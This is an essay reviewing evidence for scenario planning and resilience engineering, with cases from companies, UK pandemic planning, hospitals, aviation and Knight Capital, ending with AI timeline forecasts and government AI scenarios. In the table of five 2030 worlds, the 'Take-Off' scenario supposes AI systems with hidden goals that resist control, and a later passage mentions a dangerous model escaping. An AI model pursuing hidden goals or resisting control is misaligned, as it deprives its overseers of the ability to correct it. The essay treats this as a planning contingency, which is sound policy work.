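Accounts of failure are rare, but Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) describe one at a large company they call Beta Co. They interviewed its nine senior managers before a scenario exercise. The managers knew that new technology would eventually make their main product obsolete, and one said that if nothing changed, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". They were also afraid of moving into new businesses, where they had little experience and one recent venture had gone badly. Some said the decision belonged to the board of directors, and others said there was no hurry.

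The exercise confirmed the managers' fears. They decided that several technological changes were certain and would replace their product sooner or later. They then tested their alternatives, but none held up across the scenarios, and the company carried on as before.

Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, compare Beta with a successful case, CBC, a whisky bottler in Glasgow. CBC mainly wanted to bottle 25% more. During the workshops, its managers realised that shops and distributors were gaining power over the whole industry, and that CBC was carrying other companies' risks. It paid for large stocks of empty bottles and labels, and it kept rearranging production to meet customers' last-minute orders. The managers had considered this flexibility their great strength. They proposed that CBC manage the supply chain for its parent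 group, and about 18 months later a director said it was doing so.

Wright and colleagues explain the difference with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. According to this theory, people facing a serious threat search carefully for a solution if they believe that one exists and that they have time to find it. If every option looks dangerous and they see no solution, they avoid the problem by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of what they already do. In the interviews before the exercises, 33% of the relevant remarks by Beta's managers showed one of these forms of avoidance, compared with 13% at CBC. The researchers suggest that facilitators use such interviews to check whether a management team is ready for scenarios.

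If the researchers are right, scenario planning works best for managers who are not yet very worried, and worst for those who most need a new strategy. But a simpler explanation is that CBC had a parent company that could give it a new role, whereas Beta may not have had any good options. The researchers accept that the two companies may have differed in many other ways, such as leadership and bargaining power. Sorting the remarks also required judgement, and the researchers already knew how both exercises had ended. A fairer test would be to interview managers at twenty companies, predict which exercises will succeed, and only then run the workshops.

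The labels "success" and "failure" are also open to question. Wright and colleagues count CBC as a success because its managers changed their strategy, but they give no figures for its later profits. Before the workshops, CBC's managers had worried most about depending on two brands of whisky, and one said the company could not survive losing either. Managing the supply chain would not by itself remove that danger. At Beta, learning that no available strategy was robust could have been useful if the owners had responded by selling the business or investing less in it. The managers might have avoided the same bad news if it had come from an accurate forecast.

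### Preparing for influenza

Governments have had similar trouble acting on bad news. From 2008 to 2020 an influenza pandemic was at the top of the British government's register of national risks. Officials ranked the risks by likelihood and impact, as forecast-driven planners usually do. For each risk they described one "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is not scenario planning because it covers only a single future. The national pandemic strategy of 2011 was about influenza. It concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths, because officials thought that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading. The government also bought large stocks of antiviral drugs.

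These drugs were no use against Covid-19. Within weeks the government was relying on a national lockdown, which the strategy had not prepared it for, and it could not test people or trace their contacts on nearly the scale it needed. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It called the 2011 strategy outdated and too inflexible, and found that the government had virtually abandoned it when the pandemic began.

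Planning for influenza alone was a mistake, though officials may have been right to think it the most likely threat. Influenza caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and no coronavirus was known to have caused one in that period. But even if influenza had a 75% chance of causing the next pandemic, the country would still have a 25% chance of being unprepared.

Officials also made a forecasting error. The register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, which in the 2017 edition put the reasonable worst case at up to 100 deaths. More than 200,000 people in the UK have died with Covid-19. SARS and MERS, coronaviruses that appeared in 2002 and 2012, had not spread widely in Britain, and officials seem to have assumed that the next one would behave the same way.

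Adding a severe coronavirus scenario to the influenza one might have corrected both mistakes. It would have shown the value of testing, contact tracing and isolation, which could also slow some kinds of influenza. The inquiry similarly recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk.

Although Britain's strategy had too few scenarios, officials had worked through one for a coronavirus in February 2016, when Exercise Alice imagined an outbreak of MERS in England. The participants asked for more work on quarantine and self-isolation, among other things, but this did not lead to a national plan for a coronavirus pandemic. South Korea had a real outbreak of MERS in 2015 and afterwards made it much easier to introduce new tests quickly. The real outbreak evidently did more to change South Korea's plans than the imaginary one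 did to change Britain's.

Writing more scenarios does not guarantee that any of them will be surprising. The European Environment Agency describes an American commission's review of 20 scenario studies on national security, finished two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. All 20 studies tended to project the worries of the time into the future. In a separate comparison of 22 scenario studies, only half included a sudden break with the past, and none of those that relied on computer models did.

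Public bodies also find it harder than companies to agree on what a scenario exercise is for. Environmental policy, for example, involves many departments and interest groups with different aims, so there may be no single client to act on the results. At a Dutch planning institute, the people working on one project understood its two scenario axes in three contradictory ways. They never agreed on one interpretation, and published several reports that used the axes differently.

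### What the reviews found

Lempert and three colleagues at RAND did the study underlying the European Environment Agency's review. Lempert had good reason to hope for favourable findings about planning with multiple futures, but they found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made about scenarios. The few studies that assessed effectiveness mostly had positive results. However, the review found none that went back to organisations that had used scenarios to check thoroughly whether their strategies had turned out to be more robust.

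Rohrbeck and Kum have since provided better data on foresight in general, but later reviewers of scenario planning still make similar complaints. The literature is now large enough that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette (2023) published a review of reviews. Frith and Tapinos (2020) write in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writers explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely show how their recommended steps produce results. Oliver (2023) describes the evidence that organisations successfully carry scenario work into their strategies as "tenuous".

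Most of the published cases are success stories, which *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint". If 30 of 100 exercises succeed, and facilitators write up half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, readers will see 15 successes and three or four failures. A method that works 30% of the time will then appear to work about 80% of the time. Such selective reporting doesn't require dishonesty, since companies rarely want to advertise a failure and facilitators need new clients.

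*Evaluating effects of scenario planning* argues that medical researchers face similar difficulties and that scenario researchers can learn from their methods. In clinical trials, researchers record in a public register what they will measure before they know the results. Facilitators could likewise register, before the first workshop, which decision the exercise should inform and what would count as success. Following up even a few dozen entries five years later would show how often exercises like Beta's happen.

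## Results of resilience engineering in hospitals, aviation and software

Hospitals are the obvious place to look for evidence that resilience engineering works, because medical researchers already register trials and count harm. Harm is also common in hospitals. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 3% and 16% of hospital patients are injured by their care.

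One review searched for tools that help staff learn from work that goes well, which is the main practical idea of Safety-II. From 5,298 records, the reviewers kept 22 articles describing 16 tools. Five articles only proposed a tool. Of the 17 that collected data, five were quantitative, five qualitative and seven mixed-methods, and most of the mixed-methods studies fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria. Staff generally welcomed the tools. Most of the studies examined whether a tool gave insight into how people actually work and how it affected staff well-being. At one British children's hospital, for example, 93% of survey respondents agreed that reporting colleagues' excellent work could improve morale. Few studies measured patient outcomes.

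Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020) had found much the same in a broader review, *Resilient Health Care*. Of the 36 studies they reviewed, 29 used only qualitative methods, such as observing and interviewing staff. The reviewers concluded that researchers still needed to develop and test interventions.

### Counting cardiac arrests

One study in Birkeli and colleagues' review did measure a serious harm, cardiac arrests. Staff on a British acute medical unit chose a "save of the month", a case that had gone well, and worked out why. They then tried to repeat what had worked more reliably, and discussed the steps at daily safety briefings. Cardiac arrests fell by more than half. The review gives the fall as from 4.3 per 100 to 1.1 per 1,000, but one of those units is probably a misprint. If both rates are per 1,000, the fall was about 74%.

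That study covered a single unit and compared it only with its own past, which weakens the evidence for its remarkable result. Medical emergency teams, an older idea, had similarly promising early results. They are not usually called resilience engineering, but they combine two of Hollnagel's four potentials, monitoring and responding. A nurse who sees a patient's pulse or breathing cross a set limit can call the team before the heart stops. *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* describes a teaching hospital that started with 3.2 arrests per 1,000 admissions. The rate fell by 40% while the hospital was training its staff and was a further 23% lower once the team was working, for a total reduction of 54%.

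Australian researchers then ran a trial called MERIT, which randomly assigned 23 hospitals either to start a team or to carry on as before. In the results, published in 2005, staff at hospitals with the new teams called for emergency help much more often, but those hospitals did no better on a combined count of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Arrests fell in both groups, so a hospital that looked only at its own figures would have credited its new team with the drop. MERIT measured results for just six months and may have missed slower benefits, but the teaching hospital's researchers had warned that their own starting period might have been unusually bad.

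Gains can also fade. *Shifting the Paradigm* reports on a 26-bed children's heart unit in the United States, where staff put a sheet at each high-risk patient's bedside listing the child's alarm limits and the signs that should make a nurse call a doctor. Cardiac arrests fell below the usual rate for several months, so staff would have recorded a success if they had stopped evaluating after three months, but the improvement then disappeared.

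### Trials of resilience methods

The largest trial linked to resilience engineering tested Your Care Needs You, a programme for hospital patients aged 75 and over who are about to go home. Its designers used Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which researchers map every activity in a process and how each depends on the others. According to *Understanding the challenges and successes of implementing ‘hybrid’ interventions in healthcare settings*, they used the map to identify four things that patients have to manage at home: their health, their medicines, their daily activities, and getting help when something is wrong. Staff encouraged patients to practise these in hospital so that they and their families could fill gaps that the health service left.

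Researchers randomly assigned 39 wards in England, with 4,947 patients, to the programme or to ordinary care. Within 30 days, 17% of patients in the programme had an unplanned return to hospital, compared with 18% of patients given ordinary care. Chance could easily explain the difference. The true figure for the programme could plausibly be between about 15% and 19%.

Other results were more favourable. The British Geriatrics Society's *Dhole Eddlestone Memorial Prize 2026 awarded to a clinical trial* refers to a significant effect on readmissions after three months. The share of patients readmitted did not differ significantly even then, so the effect may be on another measure, such as the total number of readmissions. SCIE's *Supporting older people transitioning from hospital to home* estimates that the programme saves about £269 per patient and has an 89% chance of being cost-effective.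 The health gain was 0.0057 years of healthy life, or about two days. The programme may well be worth having, but much of it is ordinary patient education, and the trial can't show whether FRAM improved it.

*Can using the functional resonance analysis method* (van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch plan for a more direct test on about 30 wards. Two wards per topic would start using the method (FRAM) every two months, in random order, until all were using it. Wards still waiting would serve as the comparison. On each ward, researchers would map a process as the protocol described it and as staff carried it out, then discuss the differences with the staff.

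A weakness of the design was that it mainly measured how often staff followed the protocol. If the maps showed that nurses were right to skip a pointless check, and the ward stopped doing it, the score would go down even though care had improved.

The pandemic prevented this test. Wards joined when they had time instead of in random order, so the researchers never determined the effect on safety. In *Enhancing team process improvement*, van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) report on the nine wards that used FRAM to study how staff check patients' medicines before discharge. Three wards had made at least one change, five had only proposed changes, and one was satisfied with its existing process. On one ward, nurses had been phoning the pharmacy several times a day to ask when medicines would arrive, because some didn't know they could look it up. This was useful to learn, but a manager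 might also have learned it by asking staff.

Two studies tested whether learning from success changes a ward's safety culture, meaning shared habits such as speaking up about risks. Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros (2022), in *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*, followed a Swedish unit for newborn babies that worked closely with Hollnagel to develop its method. Staff met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon to discuss questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" Four surveys over about two years produced 151 responses and showed almost no change. Staff became slightly less likely to say they spoke up when something was about to go wrong, which was the only significant difference over time. This could be chance, given the number of comparisons, and the last survey came during the pandemic. Staff were mostly positive about the meetings but found it hard to describe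 things that had gone well. The unit also cut the meetings from daily to twice a week and didn't hold all of those.

*No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compared a Norwegian recovery unit with an intensive care unit in the same hospital. Nurses in the recovery unit could scan a code to report a colleague's excellent work, and a team studied some of the reports for lessons. Over 16 months, none of four measures of culture changed significantly compared with the intensive care unit. About 90% of the recovery unit's answers on safety climate were already positive before the programme began, which left little room for improvement. The programme's effect on that measure could have been anything from about six percentage points worse to two points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

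In interviews, the same nurses said the reports made them happier and more confident, though people who never received one could feel left out. Such enthusiasm is common in interviews about programmes of this kind. Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues cite a review in which 12 of 14 qualitative outcomes were positive, but only seven of 40 quantitative outcomes improved significantly. They did not measure harm to patients in their own study.

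### Do rules do better?

Rule-following has produced some larger measured improvements. Between 2008 and 2012 Dutch hospitals ran a national programme built on guidelines and protocols. Van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues report that the share of patients who suffered preventable harm fell from 2.3% to 1.6%. The share then stopped falling, and in a later series, which seems to count such harm differently, it was 4.0% in 2012 and 4.3% in 2016. Safety-II's supporters take this as a sign that protocols have reached their limit, but it could equally mean that hospitals relaxed once the programme ended.

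Emond, Calsbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Increased adherence to perioperative safety guidelines associated with improved patient safety outcomes*, ran the kind of trial that the FRAM researchers had hoped to run. Nine Dutch hospitals started a programme to get staff to follow surgical guidelines, which include set points where the team must stop and check. The programme improved some of these checks and made one worse. When one of the checks was properly completed, the death rate was three percentage points lower and the complication rate was eight points lower. This is a correlation, not a measured effect of the programme. Emergencies could explain part of it, because teams are then more likely to skip checks and patients are more likely to die.

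The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has had mixed results too. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world after surgeons began using it. Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that after Ontario, Canada, told all its hospitals to use the checklist, deaths across 101 of them went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. The hospitals reported using the checklist nearly all the time, but resilience engineers would suspect that the completed forms described "work as imagined" rather than what surgical teams actually did.

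Conventional investigations also leave problems unsolved. Birkeli and colleagues' review describes a London study of reports on "never events", accidents that hospitals should always be able to prevent. The researchers found 144 mismatches between the demands of the work and the resources staff had for it, and the reports proposed no action on just under half of them.

None of these studies compares the two approaches directly, but a hospital manager with money for only one programme would currently have better grounds for choosing a specific, well-tested rule. The manager could use resilience methods to find out whether staff can follow it.

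### Aviation

Airlines have too few accidents for a hospital-style trial. Roughly one flight in a million ends in an accident, and most accidents kill nobody. If a new kind of training halved the accident rate, researchers would need about 46 million flights with the training and 46 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year.

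Simulators avoid this problem because an instructor can produce an emergency on demand. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they had all practised many times, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected. They had learned from scripted training how to handle the emergencies, but much less about how to recognise when to act.

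In 2018, Landman and colleagues tested a remedy by training two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems. One group practised the problems in a predictable order, while the other practised the same skills on varied problems that were not announced beforehand. The second group did better in a surprise test that required them to apply the skills to a new situation. This is some of the best evidence for any resilience measure, because the training did not cover the test situation and the researchers observed pilots' actions rather than asking for their opinions. But the groups were small, and the test took place soon after the training.

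A general routine for surprises may also have a drawback. In a later experiment, Landman and colleagues taught pilots to calm down, observe, outline the problem and then lead. Those pilots made better decisions than an untrained group, but their immediate reactions were worse, because some went through the routine when they should have attended to the aircraft first.

The value of scores on the Resilience Assessment Grid is much less clear. Herrera and colleagues describe the result as a "snapshot" of an organisation's potential for resilience, and it reflects only what staff believe on the day they answer. To find out whether high scores predict fewer accidents, researchers would have to score many organisations and then track their accidents, which would take a very long time for airlines.

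Reported incidents are more common than accidents, but using them as a measure could make resilient organisations look less safe. Dekker and colleagues note that people in highly reliable organisations were unusually willing to report errors, so an airline that scores well on learning might also report more incidents. A fairer check would be to score airline crews or control rooms first and then see how each handles the same surprise in a simulator.

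Research on resilience in shipping is further behind. Herrera and colleagues say that it seldom includes data and that much of it remains conceptual.

### Software

Much of the best-known evidence from software consists of companies' accounts of themselves, even though software companies should be ideal for research because they have frequent failures and record them to the second.

Netflix's results are the most informative because they include a failure. On Christmas Eve 2012, about two years after the company began switching off its own servers at random as a test, a mistake at Amazon, which ran the data centres, disabled the equipment that distributes traffic among servers. Many customers could not watch anything for hours. Netflix's tests had covered the loss of single servers but not of this equipment. The company then began practising for the loss of an entire region of Amazon's network.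 In September 2015 one of those regions had serious trouble, and Netflix moved its traffic elsewhere with only a brief interruption.

This suggests that practising a failure helps when that failure happens. For resilience engineering, it matters more whether practice also helps with other failures, and the evidence from an outage at Facebook is mixed. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut the company's data centres off from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Facebook's engineers had often rehearsed losing a data centre but never the network that connected them all, so the drills didn't prevent the outage. The engineers said afterwards that the drills helped them restart their systems without overloading them.

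Gremlin, a company that sells chaos engineering tools, reported in 2021 that teams that frequently ran experiments tended to have more reliable services. The reliability may come first, because a team that is constantly repairing its service has little time for experiments that deliberately cause failures.

Companies that want to test these methods on their own records face a statistical problem. Most outages are short and a few are very long, so a single long outage can change the yearly average. Suppose a company has 20 outages a year that last an hour on average, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution. It then starts reviewing each incident without blame, which makes outages 10% shorter. There is still a 37% chance that next year's average will be longer than this year's. Davidovič, an engineer at Google, made the same point in 2021 by running simulations on real incident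 records, and advised against judging improvements by average repair time.

Case studies can at least show what incident review changes. Herrera and colleagues cite Cook and Long's work on an internet business where engineers compared unusually difficult incidents and used them to revise how experts from different teams helped one another. They believe such approaches are beginning to produce results in software and railways, by which they mean better strategies for adapting rather than fewer outages.

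### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a detailed account the following year.

Knight used a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the stock exchanges until it had filled the original. The program still contained Power Peg, a function nobody had used since 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

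In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused setting reached the eighth server and activated the old function. The function had no counter, so it kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

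The staff could see that something was badly wrong but didn't know the cause. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses accelerated.

Of the four potentials, Knight most clearly lacked the ability to respond. It had no procedure for an incident like this, and its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system went on trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. At the morning's average pace, a working limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

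Monitoring was also poor. From about 8:00, an hour and a half before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody had designed these as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Better monitoring could have prevented the loss altogether, but only if someone had understood the emails in time. An automatic stop would have worked even if nobody had understood the problem.

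Someone who prefers rules could cite Knight's failure just as well. A second technician with a checklist would probably have caught the missing file. An SEC rule already required firms like Knight to automatically block orders that exceeded preset limits, and the commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The rule required the same ability to stop that a resilience engineer would have recommended.

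### Why the evidence is thin

If a colleague had noticed the missing file at seven that morning, the technician would have copied it across, and there would have been no SEC report and perhaps no record at all. Most good recoveries go unrecorded in this way, so researchers know far more about how organisations fail than about how often they nearly fail.

The existing records can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Seeking systems-based facilitators of safety and healthcare resilience*, Leon, Hogan and Jani (2024) looked for the four potentials in 60 hospital incident reports about drugs that prevent blood clots, and found all four. In one case, a nurse gave a patient a dose and signed for it, and only then did an alert show that the patient had already had the drug that morning. The researchers treat such alerts as a sign that the hospital anticipates double doses. But this alert came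 too late, so it could also be a sign that the hospital doesn't anticipate them. The patient came to no harm in 52 of the 60 cases, which makes the more favourable interpretation tempting.

Critics of the field complain of this circularity. The diagnosis of Knight Capital has the same defect, because anyone who knows the outcome can find a missing potential in hindsight. Many other firms in 2012 may have had unread emails and no emergency procedure without losing any money as a result.

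Success is also difficult to define. Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*, attribute the slow growth of evidence partly to concepts that are hard to measure. They ask how researchers should choose which successes to study when so many things go right. In their model, no adjustment is right or wrong in itself, because one that helps on a quiet evening may do harm on a busy one. This is probably true, but it leaves researchers without a definite measure of success.

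### What a convincing test would look like

Researchers would first have to score each ward's four potentials and either publish or seal the scores. They would then randomly assign wards to a resilience programme, a rule-based programme that took up just as much staff time, or neither. Without the rule-based group, they could not tell whether any benefit came from resilience methods or simply from serious attention to safety. After a year or two, doctors who did not know each ward's assignment would read a sample of patients' records and count the injuries.

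Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose 10% of patients normally suffer harm and a good programme would reduce this to 8%. If patients' outcomes were independent, about 3,200 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But patients on the same ward share nurses and routines, so their outcomes tend to be similar. If the correlation between outcomes on the same ward were 0.02, a trial sampling 100 patients per ward would need about 9,600 patients, or 96 wards, in each group. Your Care Needs You, a big trial by the standards of the field, had 39 wards in total.

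A software company could do something similar for much less. It might take 200 of the separate programs that make up its service and randomly choose half for six months of fault injection. Outside engineers would then cause failures in all 200, of kinds that no team had practised, and measure how many users each failure affected and for how long. If the teams that had practised did better, this would support Woods's claim that small failures build general skill. If they did better only on failures they had already seen, chaos engineering would still be useful for finding known kinds of fault.

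## Scenario planning for advanced AI

Advanced AI will arrive only once, so nobody can compare its arrival under two different plans, whereas a software company can cause 200 failures and count the results. AI planners have to rely on what experts expect, and experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, what will follow, and what would count as arrival.

### Forecasts and definitions

Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI developer Google DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which could also devise new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal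 AGI" by 2028*). Legg has since provisionally raised his 50% estimate to 65%. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute put a stricter question to a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments).

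| Who | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | An agent can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
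| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

An AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer and programmer but not the best air traffic controllers might pass Legg's test but would fail the panel's. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

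The last two rows come from one survey, and much of the 69-year gap between them probably comes from its wording, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the survey told people to consider whether machines could do every job, not whether anyone would use them.

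People would still disagree about AGI even if they agreed on definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. People also disagree about what AGI would lead to. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would happen if AI sped up AI research. METR, which tests AI models, wanted the survey because some people expect such a speed-up to transform the economy and others doubt it. AI therefore fits the definition of deep uncertainty well.

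### How past forecasts have scored

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers.

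Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. If the question is scored as yes-or-no, those forecasts have Brier scores of 1.67 and 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of AI models, experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters 9.7%.

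The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasters were too optimistic about carbon capture, however. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suited these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

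The institute's researchers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Good short-term forecasters disagreed about those risks roughly as much as bad ones did, so these scores are little help to planners deciding whom to trust about the longer term.

The institute's newer panel also seems to have underestimated progress. In April and May 2026, its members forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic. The record had made 84% of the expected rise with more than seven months of the year left.

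### Forecasts as material for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should stop looking for the right date and use forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners don't wait for agreement on the probability of a war over Taiwan before deciding how to respond to one. They prepare for contingencies that are plausible, serious and difficult, and the review recommends treating the early arrival of AGI in the same way. (Language models wrote most of the review's text, under the direction of RAND researchers who checked the facts and citations.)

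The reviewers still trust some forecasting evidence and rate three signals highly: growth in the computing power available for training AI, the amount of investment, and the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects.

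The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous. It depends on the methods being independent, but the people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build models all read the same news and often one another's work. The review itself warns that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same errors.

Some preparations look useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring officials who understand AI and can test it. Sarma and colleagues would time other preparations according to what they address. Security measures should begin once a model has demonstrated the relevant abilities, even if nobody is selling it yet, while help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs, provided that governments have already built the means to deliver it. Sarma and colleagues also present the case against preparing too heavily for AGI to arrive early, noting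 that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe.

Two proposed triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far off are AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The second needs a clearer definition of how to measure the share of research automated. If AI does 60 of a laboratory's 100 research tasks, but those 60 used to take up only 20% of its researchers' time, the laboratory has passed the trigger measured by tasks but is far below it measured by time. Only the laboratory has the records needed to check this.

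The review also cautions against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute them when the time comes, so the review favors indicators that prompt a fresh assessment instead. This reduces the harm from false alarms but makes the triggers much weaker than Northmoor Grid's, which commit the company to start building a line. Officials can reassess a danger and then do little, as Britain's did after rehearsing a coronavirus outbreak in 2016.

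### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted a stronger kind of trigger called an if-then commitment, in which a company promises to take specified safety measures if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might promise not to release it until it has better protection against misuse and theft. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe these commitments as partly avoiding the need for prediction, because they settle who must act and how without anyone having to know when action will be needed.

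The company still has to judge how fast the ability will grow, unless it is willing to stop and wait. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the safety measures take a year to put in place. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every $d$ months, and the measures take $L$ months, the company must start when models reach

$$h_{\text{start}}=h_{\text{danger}}\times 2^{-L/d}$$

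Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that task length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the company should start at about 12 hours. But the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts task length at about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. At that pace, the company should start at 2.5 hours.

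A company that stopped development on reaching the threshold would not need this forecast, but it could lose ground if rivals carried on. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its competitors. They add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. The commitments also bind only the companies, so a government will need its own powers and staff if a dangerous model escapes or is stolen.

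### Five worlds for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science has written the most developed official AI scenarios. For its first set, created in 2023 and published in 2025, more than 70 experts helped to choose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the report on that set, includes scenarios called "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints".

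The office rewrote the scenarios in June 2026 because AI had changed so much, and now uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how well countries cooperate.

| World | AI by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, few lost jobs, most harms contained |
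| Open Frontier | The same | Many companies and countries compete, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with hidden goals that resist control |

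The stories leave out any action by the British government, so officials can test their own policies in each world. A finance ministry might find, for example, that a tax system based on wages raises enough money in Slow Burn and far too little in Transformation Economy. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers governments a similar set of four scenarios.

The British office gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, but some of its findings are forecasts. It expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which makes the Open Frontier scenario less likely than the others. Nobody will score this forecast the way they would score a stated probability.

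The office's five scenarios also leave a gap, which it partly acknowledges, because they generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. None has AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything while laws, costs and distrust keep it out of most workplaces, so a policy could work in all five scenarios and still fail in that one.

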